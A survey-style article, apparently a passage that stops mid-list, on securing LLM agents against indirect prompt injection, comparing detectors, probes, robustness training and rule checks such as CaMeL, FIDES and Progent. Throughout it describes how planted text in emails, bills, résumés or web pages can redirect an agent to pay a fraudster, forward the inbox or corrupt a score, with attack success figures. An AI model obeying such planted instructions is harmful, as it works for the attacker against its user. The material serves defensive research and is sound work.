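# Securing LLM agents against indirect prompt injection without a reliable detector

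## How text that an agent reads can redirect it

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that continues whatever text it receives. The attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or file that someone else's model later reads. If the model follows them, it works for the attacker while still appearing to work for its user. The damage can be serious when the model can act as well as write, because it may send messages, move money or delete records for the attacker.

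The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022, when the attacker was usually a person typing hostile instructions into a chatbot. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that an application blurs the line between data and instructions when it fetches outside text and passes it to a model, which lets third parties steer a model they have no access to. They showed this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and their own test applications, and with less consistent results on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. The possible harms they list include data theft, fraud, falsified answers and loss of service.

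### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, contrasts agents with models that take one input and return one output. An agent keeps track of a task over many turns, plans a series of actions and changes things outside itself.

Suppose a user has received a bill by email and asks an agent to pay it. The work then goes roughly like this:

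1. The agent software puts together a text for the model. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each available tool, and the user's request.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request for an action. Here it asks for a search of the inbox. The model runs nothing itself; the software around it does the search.
3. The software adds the tool output, in this case the text of the email and the bill, to everything the model has received so far. This growing text is the model's context.
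4. The model processes the whole context again and produces its next decision. It might ask for another search, or it might call the payment tool with an account number and an amount copied from the bill.
5. The software makes the payment and adds the bank's confirmation to the context. The loop continues until the model writes an answer to the user instead of another tool call.

The fourth step has to depend on text that arrived in the third. The user never gave the account number or the amount, so the agent cannot pay the bill without taking them from the email.

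A stranger can write part of that text, because anyone can send mail to the user's address and the bill itself may come from a fraudster. The stranger could plant text to make the agent pay the stranger's account instead of the supplier's, pay too much, or do something unrelated to the bill, such as forwarding the user's other emails. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) distinguishes the injected instruction, which is the wording the attacker plants, from the attack target, which is the outcome the attacker wants. An attacker can word the instruction for a single target in any number of ways, so a defence that examines wording faces a different problem from one that examines payments.

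Criminals have begun to try something close to this. On October 22, 2026, Sublime Security, a company that sells email protection, observed an invoice-fraud campaign with instructions for email agents planted in the messages. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the invoices were for around $88,000 and typically went to financial controllers. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similar discovery by Barracuda, another security company, earlier that month. These sightings show that attackers consider the method worth trying, but not how often it succeeds.

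### Why planted text can act as an instruction

A model receives its context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The system prompt, the user's request and a stranger's email are all part of that sequence, and the model computes each new token from all of it.

The software uses special markers to show where the user's text begins and where a tool output begins. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the tool marker as meant for outside content that the model may use but should never obey. Developers also train models to prioritize the system prompt over the user and the user over third-party content. But the markers are tokens too, and training only makes a model more likely to follow the distinctions they mark. No mechanism stops a sentence in an email from influencing the model's next decision just as a sentence from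 the user would. Ye and colleagues found that models identify who wrote a passage more by how it sounds than by its marker.

Older systems had the same weakness, and engineers removed it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Engineers solved this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a field such as a search box. Programmers now define the structure of the command before they insert the user's input, so the database cannot treat that input as a command.

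In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two attacks misleads people. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection received. A database engine handles commands and data differently, which gives defenders a boundary to enforce, whereas an LLM only predicts the next token and has no such boundary. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attribute the difference to SQL's formal grammar, which a program can use to separate code from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar.

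### Who is trusted and who is not

A threat model sets out what an attacker can do, what the defender assumes, and what is at stake. Narisetty and colleagues write that disputes about whether a defence works are often about the threat model.

In their version, an attack threatens the integrity of the agent's actions, such as whether a payment goes to the right account, and the confidentiality of the data the agent can reach. The user, the developer and the agent software are trusted, but part of the environment is not. Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that its user, developer or operator did not write or vouch for, including web pages, incoming email, files, most tool outputs, messages from other agents and notes saved from earlier sessions. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) makes the same division and calls the environment "partially compromised",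 meaning, for example, that some of the emails in an inbox are hostile and nobody knows which.

The attacker controls at least one source of untrusted content but cannot alter the model or the code around it. In the strict version of this threat model, the attacker also knows how the system works, including its defences, and can revise the attack after each failure. Trusting the user carries some risk, because a user can unknowingly paste a stranger's text into a request, and the agent will then treat that text as the user's own.

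Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which users attack their own model to get something its developer forbids. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attack defeats, which is the designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore gives only limited help against injection. A request to pay a bill is ordinary, and the payment is wrong only because of who asked for it.

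Indirect injection can also be more effective than direct injection. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of six cooperating agents and found that 43% of attacks through tool outputs succeeded, compared with 19% of attacks through user input. Indirect injection also takes little effort. *AgentCanary* (2026) points out that an attacker can plant text once in a shared page or document and reach every agent that later opens it.

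### What the measures mean

A detector is a model that scores texts for injections and blocks any that score above a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of injected texts it blocks, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts it blocks. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other.

The false alarm rate also depends on the unit of counting. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) counts false alarms per run, meaning per complete task, while other work counts them per text. If a detector flags 1% of harmless emails and a task involves reading 20 of them, about 18% of harmless runs will set off an alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

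A rule check is ordinary program code outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call according to a fixed set of rules, called its policy. In the bill example, the policy might allow payments only to accounts the user has already approved. The check does not need to recognise the planted text, because it examines only the payment.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. Careful tests measure this outcome separately from the defence's own alarms. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* counts an attack as successful if the defence detects it only after the harm is done. The rate should also be reported with the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, in coding tasks: 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with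 ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The last figure is the relevant one when an attacker can send a hundred emails.

A static attack test uses a fixed list of attack texts. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the texts in response to the defence. The two tests can give very different results for the same defence. Nasr and colleagues tested one defence that marks off part of the model's input with special tokens and another that repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Static attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

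### AgentDojo, the common test

Much of the evidence on defences comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four settings filled with invented emails, accounts and bookings. It has 97 tasks for a user to request and 27 goals for an attacker. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives 629 security cases.

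| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs | A typical user task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Count today's appointments |
| Slack (team messaging) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Invite a colleague whose address is on her website |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Pay the bill in a named file |

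In each case the benchmark places the attacker's text where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. The agent then works on the user's task, and program code checks the result, for example whether money moved and to whom. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over an LLM judge because a successful injection might also mislead the judge. They report the attack success rate and two measures of usefulness. The first is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present, and the second is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task correctly despite the attack.

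In the first tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time against GPT-4o, then a leading model, perhaps because the attacker controlled so much of what the agent read there. A detector raised so many false alarms that the agent became markedly less useful. It worked better to make the model choose its tools before it read any untrusted content and to allow it no others afterwards, which cut attack success to 7.5%. This restriction doesn't help in the bill example, where the agent needs the payment tool for its legitimate task and the attacker wants it to use the same tool. The researchers found this overlap in 17% of their cases.

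Researchers still rely on AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on it, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 pairings. But its tasks are fairly predictable. Xiang and colleagues note that only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan because of what it reads during the task, which makes defences that fix the plan at the start look more effective than they are. AgentDojo's makers designed it to accept adaptive attacks, but most published scores on it come from static ones.

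Newer models are still vulnerable. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with longer tasks, tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs. A substantial fraction of the attacks succeeded, and greater capability did not by itself make a model more resistant.

### Four views on what to do

Some researchers work on better detectors and on training models to be less likely to follow planted text. Narisetty and colleagues compare systems whose designers assume that an attacker can always manipulate the model, and put a rule check between the model and its tools. Xiang and colleagues think fixed rules cannot settle every case. They would let a model judge some cases from a narrow, structured view of the facts, and have a person decide the ambiguous ones. David C expects some attacks to succeed whatever the defence, and advises organisations to limit what an agent can reach, watch for signs of compromise, and avoid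 using LLMs for work where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

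## The case for better detectors and more resistant models

Researchers who build detectors and train models to resist injection want to fix the weakness where it arises, in the way a model reads its context. If the model treated a stranger's email only as data, and never as instructions, developers could leave the rest of the agent as it is. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind tried to do this with its Gemini models. They do not expect a guarantee, and say that most defences improve security by making an attack harder and more expensive, even if it remains possible in theory.

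This view covers five kinds of method. They differ in how much access to the model they need, which largely determines who can use them.

| Method | What it needs | Cost while the agent runs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier | Labelled examples of injected and harmless text | One small-model call per tool output | Fast screening for any agent |
| Judge model | A second capable model | At least one large-model call per check | A verdict that takes the user's request into account |
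| Activation probe | The agent model's internal values, labelled agent runs | Very little | Cheap screening that reflects the whole context |
| Robustness training | The model's weights, examples with simulated injections, a role label on every input | None | A model that ignores planted instructions |
| Architectural separation | The weights, changes to the model's code, further training, role labels | A small change to the model's computation | A mark of origin that wording cannot alter |

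### Screening what the agent reads

The simplest detector is a small language model trained on examples of injected and harmless text. Meta's Prompt Guard is a well-known example. The agent software sends every tool output to the detector before the main model sees it, and can then drop a flagged output, cut out the suspicious passage or ask for a closer look. Cutting out one passage keeps the rest of an email usable, but few defences are that precise. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 41 defences and found only six that work on passages or single tokens.

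A text classifier works with any model, including one that a company rents from a provider and cannot look inside. But it judges the text without knowing the task. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that two versions of Prompt Guard were near chance at telling apart emails that differed in one clause claiming authority.

Developers often put a slower check behind a fast filter. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes this arrangement. The filter passes whatever it flags to the second check, such as a larger model that takes about a second per item, instead of blocking it. A false alarm then adds about a second of computing instead of causing the task to fail.

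The larger model acts as a judge, and its input matters a good deal. Shi and colleagues tested two versions. One judge receives the retrieved data and the agent's response, and checks whether the response follows instructions in the data. The other receives the user's request and the response, with the untrusted content removed, and checks whether the response is plausible given the request.

Each version has a weakness in the bill example. The first judge reads the stranger's email, so the stranger can try to manipulate the judge as well as the agent. The second judge is better protected, but it receives only a request to pay a bill and a payment to some account. It cannot check whether the account is the supplier's, because that information was in the email.

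*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate method that replays the agent's decision. It saves the agent's state each time a tool returns output. Before the agent acts, AgentSentry has the model choose again from the same state, with instructions stripped out of the tool output. If the model chooses the same action, the user's request probably supports it. If it doesn't, the stripped text probably caused the original choice, and the agent continues from the cleaned output. Earlier replay and alignment checks usually stopped the task instead.

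AgentSentry does not need access to the model's internals. In its AgentDojo tests with three rented models, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed an average of 76% of user tasks under attack. It requires several extra model calls at each step it examines.

### Reading the model's internal state

At each layer, a model turns its context into long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Kale and Vishwanath apply their probe to the activations at the last token before the agent's reply begins. By then the model has processed both the user's request and the tool output, so the probe has information that a text classifier lacks. The probe also adds very little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

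*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compares several other detectors, which look elsewhere in the model. One, Attention Tracker, monitors the model's attention (how strongly it draws on each part of the context) for a shift from the user's instruction to the planted one. Another reads the final token of the prompt at a single layer where injected and clean inputs separate well.

All of these methods need access to the model's internal values, so companies that provide models and teams that host an open model can use them, but a business that rents a model cannot. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products.

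The researchers also found that a probe can score well by relying on cues other than the injected text. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable moments and make the tool output longer. A simple classifier given seven numbers about position and length, but none of the text, scored between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Probes trained in the usual way had learned some of the same shortcuts. When the researchers removed the injection and left everything else unchanged, these probes still flagged most of the resulting harmless cases.

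Kale and Vishwanath's remedy was to add those clean copies to the training data, along with harmless notices formatted like attacks. In applications the probe had seen in training, this cut second checks from about 315,000 to 74,000 per million tool outputs, reducing checking time from 88 hours to 21. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but how many attacks the probe caught depended on the model and the threshold.

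*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses a probe to insert a reminder at the start of the model's reasoning instead of blocking anything. A false alarm then adds a few words to the reasoning, and the task continues.

### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Detectors do not make the model itself less likely to follow injected instructions. Training is meant to do that. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), the first influential design, adapts the fix for SQL injection by taking the developer's prompt and the outside data as separate inputs. A front end joins them with reserved markers and deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker cannot forge the boundary. The researchers then train the model on examples with extra instructions in the data, where the correct answer ignores them. In their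 tests, this cut the success rate of every hand-written attack to below 2%.

*SecAlign* (2024) kept the separate inputs and changed the training. Each example contains a planted instruction and two possible answers. The good one does what the user asked, and the bad one does what the planted text asked. For either answer y to the input x, let r(y) be the amount by which training has changed its log-probability:

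r(y) = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the model at the start. Training then minimises

loss = −log σ(β · [r(good) − r(bad)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. The loss falls as the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. This is direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train models on pairs of answers.

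The method damaged larger models in a way that the first tests had missed. When *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The training examples had always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction in any message, which in ordinary use was often the user's request.

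The revised training recipe puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning and uses the model's own answers as training examples. The model trained this way completed 84.5% of the tasks, and the success rate of static attacks fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. Only that model completed more tasks after the training. Three others, with between 4 and 109 billion parameters, completed about one or two percentage points fewer AgentDojo tasks. The trained model runs as fast as the original.

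Model companies use a more general version, a ranking of sources known as the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which places application developers between the system prompt and the user. The model applies each source's instructions in turn, from highest rank to lowest. Let B be the set of replies still allowed, and C the set that the next source's instructions permit. B then becomes B ∩ C, the replies in both sets. If no reply is in both, the model ignores the lower-ranking instructions and B stays the same.

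Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on this rule with reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies. A second model kept writing new conflicting messages to challenge the latest version, and ordinary code graded the replies. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Performance fell slightly elsewhere. For example, the model's chat replies were preferred to those of an older OpenAI model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

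The rule as written only settles conflicts between instructions. A planted request to forward the user's emails does not conflict with the user's request to pay a bill, since an agent could do both. To stop the agent from forwarding the emails, a higher-ranking source must forbid acting on requests in tool outputs, or training must teach the model to treat them as unauthorised. StruQ and SecAlign avoid this problem by training the model to ignore every instruction in the data, but the model then also ignores instructions that the user wanted it to follow.

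### Building the distinction into the model

Training doesn't change the form of the model's input, which is still a single sequence in which a word looks the same whoever wrote it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that perfect prevention is impossible under those conditions, which is one reason to change the design.

A model can mark a token's role in its embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the token when it enters the model. Instructional segment embeddings add a learned list of numbers that depends on the role. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, splitting its numbers into pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The word "pay" then enters the model as a different input in an email than in the user's request, and nothing a stranger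 writes can undo the rotation. The model still needs further training to use the difference.

To measure the effect, Zverev and colleagues placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of an input. A model scores well if it follows the unrelated instruction in the instruction part but ignores it in the data part. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over ordinary training, without using any attack examples, while segment embeddings gave no consistent gain. The models had 7 to 13 billion parameters, and each test was a single exchange with no tools.

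Two designs from October 2026 change less of the model. *LTBD* (2026) trains only the embeddings of four markers placed around the trusted and untrusted parts of the input. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds gates to the attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token contributes to what the model computes next. Every head has one gate for each combination of trusted text, untrusted text and formatting markers. A gate g multiplies the head's attention weight by σ(g), a number between 0 and 1, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Training can nearly close the untrusted-text gates of a head that picks up instructions, while other heads still read information such as an account number from the same text.

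The gates have 46,080 parameters in Llama 3.3 70B, compared with the 349 million that SecAlign's training adjusts. Shilov and colleagues tested them on that model and a 20-billion-parameter one, using four agent benchmarks. The test was much larger than ASIDE's, and most of the results are encouraging. On AgentDojo, the success rate of static attacks against the 70B model fell from 23.1% to 0.9%, and the model completed no fewer tasks. The gates also held up better than SecAlign against attacks that adapted to them.

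Some of the findings are less favourable. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more changeable tasks, the gates cut the share of tasks the 70B model completed from 33.7% to 18.3%. The smaller model also reported fewer attacks with the gates, flagging 3% of the injections in a set of emails, compared with 11% without them. When Shilov and colleagues applied ASIDE to the smaller model, the model lost nearly all ability to call tools, so ASIDE's promising early scores do not yet carry over to agents.

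Researchers also disagree about the side effects of training. Shilov and colleagues found that the Meta-SecAlign model scored 16% on a knowledge test when the prompt included five worked examples, against 56% for the original model. Meta-SecAlign's developers report about 68% for both models on the same benchmark. The original model's scores differ too, so the two groups must have run the test differently. In the failures that Shilov and colleagues inspected, Meta-SecAlign often answered one of the worked examples instead of the question. Anyone deploying such a model would need to test it on the prompts they use.

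*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists as an open question whether a model can provably separate instructions from data at a practical level of capability, scale and cost. *Heads of Security* shows that a partial separation is practical at 70 billion parameters, but it offers no proof and says that a capable attacker might still succeed.

### Why imperfect layers can be worth having

These methods are appealing because they require few changes to an agent. A developer can put a classifier in front of an existing system, or replace its model with a more resistant one, without rewriting the tools or writing a policy for every action. The agent can still read a document and then decide what to do next, which matters for research, travel planning and other tasks whose steps nobody can list in advance.

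Text-level and model-level defences leave the agent free to use facts it discovers, but they often make it worse at following legitimate instructions it discovers. Some tasks require the agent to follow outside instructions, such as the installation steps for a piece of software, and Shilov and colleagues accept that strict separation does not suit such tasks. Wang and colleagues class nearly all the text-level and model-level defences in their survey as supporting only tasks that do not depend on what the agent finds while working.

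Better detectors and more resistant models have a clearer advantage over checks on a model's actions when the attacker wants to corrupt an answer. *StruQ* gives the example of an employer who uses a model to score job applications and an applicant who hides an instruction in a résumé to award the top mark. The model calls no forbidden tool and sends nothing to anyone, so a check on its actions finds nothing wrong, even though the score is corrupted. A model that ignores the hidden instruction prevents this, and a detector may catch the instruction. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) cites a study of about 200,000 real résumés that found hidden injections in roughly 1% of them.

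*ResumeShield* is weaker evidence. It marks off the résumé as data, and no attack changed the outcome in its test of 104 invented documents. But the test used a simulated screening model that looked for commands only outside the marked section, so the perfect result follows from how Barach built the simulation. Ignoring instructions also doesn't help against lies that contain no command, such as a false qualification or a fraudulent account number. The study Barach cites found that invented qualifications can work more reliably than planted instructions.

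Detectors may also help where rules are based on wrong assumptions about whom to trust. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) argues that attacks by insiders and sources with the wrong trust label still need a classifier's judgement. A rule that relies on the label will let such content through.

A detector and a resistant model can stop more attacks together than either can alone. Suppose the detector misses 10% of injected texts and the model, without a detector, would follow 5% of them. If the two failures are independent, 0.5% of attacks succeed. In practice they are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker can look for a text that gets past both.

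Shi and colleagues found that 94.6% of attacks in their hardest scenario still succeeded against Gemini 2.5 after it was trained against injections. A warning not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted content, cut this to 6.2%. Most of the reduction came from the warning, since it had held attacks to 10.8% on the earlier Gemini 2.0, which lacked that training. The warning can also interfere when a user wants to share private information with someone.

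The case for layered defenses is strongest against cheap attacks that criminals send to many people at once. Shi and colleagues took attack texts that had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and tried them unchanged on Gemini 2.5, where they worked 18% of the time. An attacker would have to develop new texts, but that need not be expensive. One that was highly successful against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash had cost less than $10 to produce. The researchers warn that the 18% figure alone would have made Gemini 2.5 look safer than it was.

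Newer models are harder still to attack. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic found no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% with the previous model. Repeated attempts can still succeed, however. Earlier in 2026, VentureBeat reported that in one setting where Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

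Supporters of this approach mostly accept that it also needs defences outside the model. *SecAlign* recommends combining its training with detection and system-level defences. In an engineering post of May 2026, Anthropic calls its classifiers, probes and training strong, but says they shape only what an agent tends to do. The company also sets hard limits on what the agent can reach, for example by keeping passwords and access keys out of the environment where it runs.

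## The case for enforcing rules outside the model

Hard limits can keep passwords out of an agent's reach. A rule check can also restrict how the agent uses the tools it has, by allowing or blocking each tool call, even when planted text controls the model.

The main argument for rule checks is that attackers can keep trying until something works. Willison (2025) points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a detector that catches 99% of injections still fails as a security measure, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. A program that checks an account number against a list of approved ones returns the same result however the attacker words the email.

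The program also has an easier task than a detector, because an email can contain anything, whereas a tool call consists of a tool's name and a few arguments of known types, such as a recipient and an amount. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) add in *Progent* that an agent affects the outside world only through its tool calls, which makes them a natural place for a check. However, someone has to write the rules, and the program can apply only rules that depend on the call itself and on what the system has recorded about its arguments.

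### Three ideas from the 1970s

In 1977 Kenneth Biba described a way to protect data from corruption by people who should have no influence over it. His scheme gives every program and piece of data an integrity level. In the strict version, a program may not read data below its own level or write data above it. An agent cannot work under that rule because it has to read strangers' emails. A looser version lets a program read anything, but lowers the program's level to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. An agent that has read a stranger's email then counts as no more trustworthy than the stranger, and may not make a payment.

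A reference monitor is a component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson wrote that it must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to verify that it works. A language model is far too large to verify this way, but a few hundred lines of code that inspect tool calls might be small enough.

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its current job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formulated it in 1975. An agent summarising a report does not need to send email, so the email tool should be unavailable to it, even if it reads planted instructions to send a message.

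CaMeL and FIDES, two of the systems below, mainly apply Biba's idea, and Progent mainly applies least privilege. All three need the properties of a reference monitor for their security guarantees to hold.

### CaMeL writes the plan before it reads anything

Edoardo Debenedetti and others at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. To explain it, Willison gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

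1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there. The privileged model never receives the email itself.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs Bob's address, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model. This model has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
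4. The interpreter stores the answer with tags, which CaMeL's designers call capabilities. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. Values computed from the address keep the record of where it came from.
5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter runs a policy function on the call, its arguments and their tags. The function allows the call only if the address is trusted. If it isn't, the system can ask the user.

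Text planted in the email reaches only the quarantined model. It cannot make the agent forward the inbox, because the program has no line that does so, but it can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) had proposed the split into two models without the tags. The DeepMind researchers showed that an attacker could exploit that design to have a document sent to the wrong person, and that the tags and the policy function prevent this.

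The design doesn't need access to a model's weights, so it works with rented models. It can also improve privacy, because the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine. The company that provides the privileged model then never receives the user's emails.

CaMeL's policy functions check each tool call as it is made. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before anything runs. Their system translates the program into a diagram of every path it could take, marks where each value will come from, and uses a model checker (a program that searches all such paths) to look for one that breaks a rule. One of their rules forbids passing the payment tool a recipient or amount from an untrusted source. Under that rule, the plan to pay a bill from the inbox would fail this check before the agent opened any email, because the program already shows that the account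 number will come from one.

Nikolaou and colleagues' method can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. If a plan fails the check, the checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model can try to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### FIDES labels everything the agent reads

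CaMeL's plan stays fixed once the program starts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that instead keeps the ordinary agent loop. In that loop, a model, here called the planner, chooses each step after the previous one finishes.

Every piece of data in FIDES has a provenance label with two parts. The integrity part marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality part lists who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read the result. For example, if Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of the two.

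Applied directly, these rules would stop most agents early. The planner's context would become untrusted as soon as it contained one stranger's email, and every later action would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted data in variables and giving the planner only their names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without processing its contents, or use an isolated model with no tools to extract something from it. FIDES stores the result in another variable with the same untrusted label.

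Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the content of the data. The planner can then open a variable, which makes its context untrusted, or it can query the isolated model for a yes-or-no answer and open only that. A policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text, because one bit is too small to contain an instruction.

Suppose the user asks FIDES to pay the bill in the inbox. The planner searches the inbox and receives the name of a variable in place of the email's text. It asks the isolated model for the account number and the amount, receives two more variables, and requests a payment with them. Before the payment tool runs, FIDES fills in the real values. The request then has these labels:

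| Part of the request | Where it came from | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the payment tool | The planner, working from the user's request | Trusted |
| Recipient's account number | The bill, through the isolated model | Untrusted |
| Amount | The bill, through the isolated model | Untrusted |

Costa and colleagues give a strict policy for actions with consequences, under which the tool choice and every argument must be trusted. Writing T for trusted, U for untrusted and ⊔ for the combination of labels, the check computes

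T ⊔ U ⊔ U = U

and blocks the payment. The decision is the same whether the bill is genuine or fraudulent, because the code has no opinion about the bill. It checks only that a stranger could have written the account number.

Their AgentDojo tests used a looser policy for payments, which checks the label on the tool choice but not the labels on the arguments. That policy allows the same payment, so if the bill is fraudulent, the money goes to the fraudster. It prevents planted text from causing a payment the user never asked for, but it does not protect the details of one the user did ask for.

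With FIDES, an operator can choose an intermediate policy, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in its body. For payments, an operator could look up the account number in a list of approved payees and treat a match as trusted. The agent would then pay the bill if the supplier was on the list, and the user would have to approve any new account.

### Progent limits each tool to the task

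Progent checks each tool call against a list of rules, without tracking where the values in the call came from. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule can allow Slack messages only to Alice. Rules that forbid take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an error message explaining why the call was blocked, so it can continue with the rest of the task.

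Writing such a list by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes it. The developers' main example is a user who asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The model bases the first policy on the request alone and allows only a search for that email. Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes a second policy that adds the tools for reading email and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, a third policy limits messages to that account. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the check blocks the attempt and the agent still posts the summary.

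The model that updates the policy reads tool outputs, so an attacker can try to manipulate it too. Progent therefore has a fixed procedure for accepting updates. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old policy did not. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, makes this comparison. Anything that widens the policy needs approval, from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. Shi, He and colleagues call the result monotonic confinement: between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink. In their AgentDojo tests, 6% of updates needed approval.

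In the bill example, the user's request names no account. If the first policy allows no payments, adding the account from the bill widens the policy and needs approval. But if the first policy allows payments to any account, because the task plainly involves a payment, then limiting payments to the account in the bill narrows the policy and takes effect automatically, even if the account belongs to a fraudster. Progent controls how much an agent may do, so preventing this fraud would require a separate rule about where the account number comes from.

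### Designs from 2026

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, combine rules for each tool with rules about sources. Before deployment, developers list every argument through which an attacker could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment, and give each one a default rule. When a user makes a request, a model called the router reads the request and trusted facts about the user's account, but no tool outputs. It can change the default rule for an argument to suit the task. The most common rules accept a value only if it appears in one of these places:

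- the user's request or verified identity;
- content from a sender the user named, if the platform has authenticated that sender;
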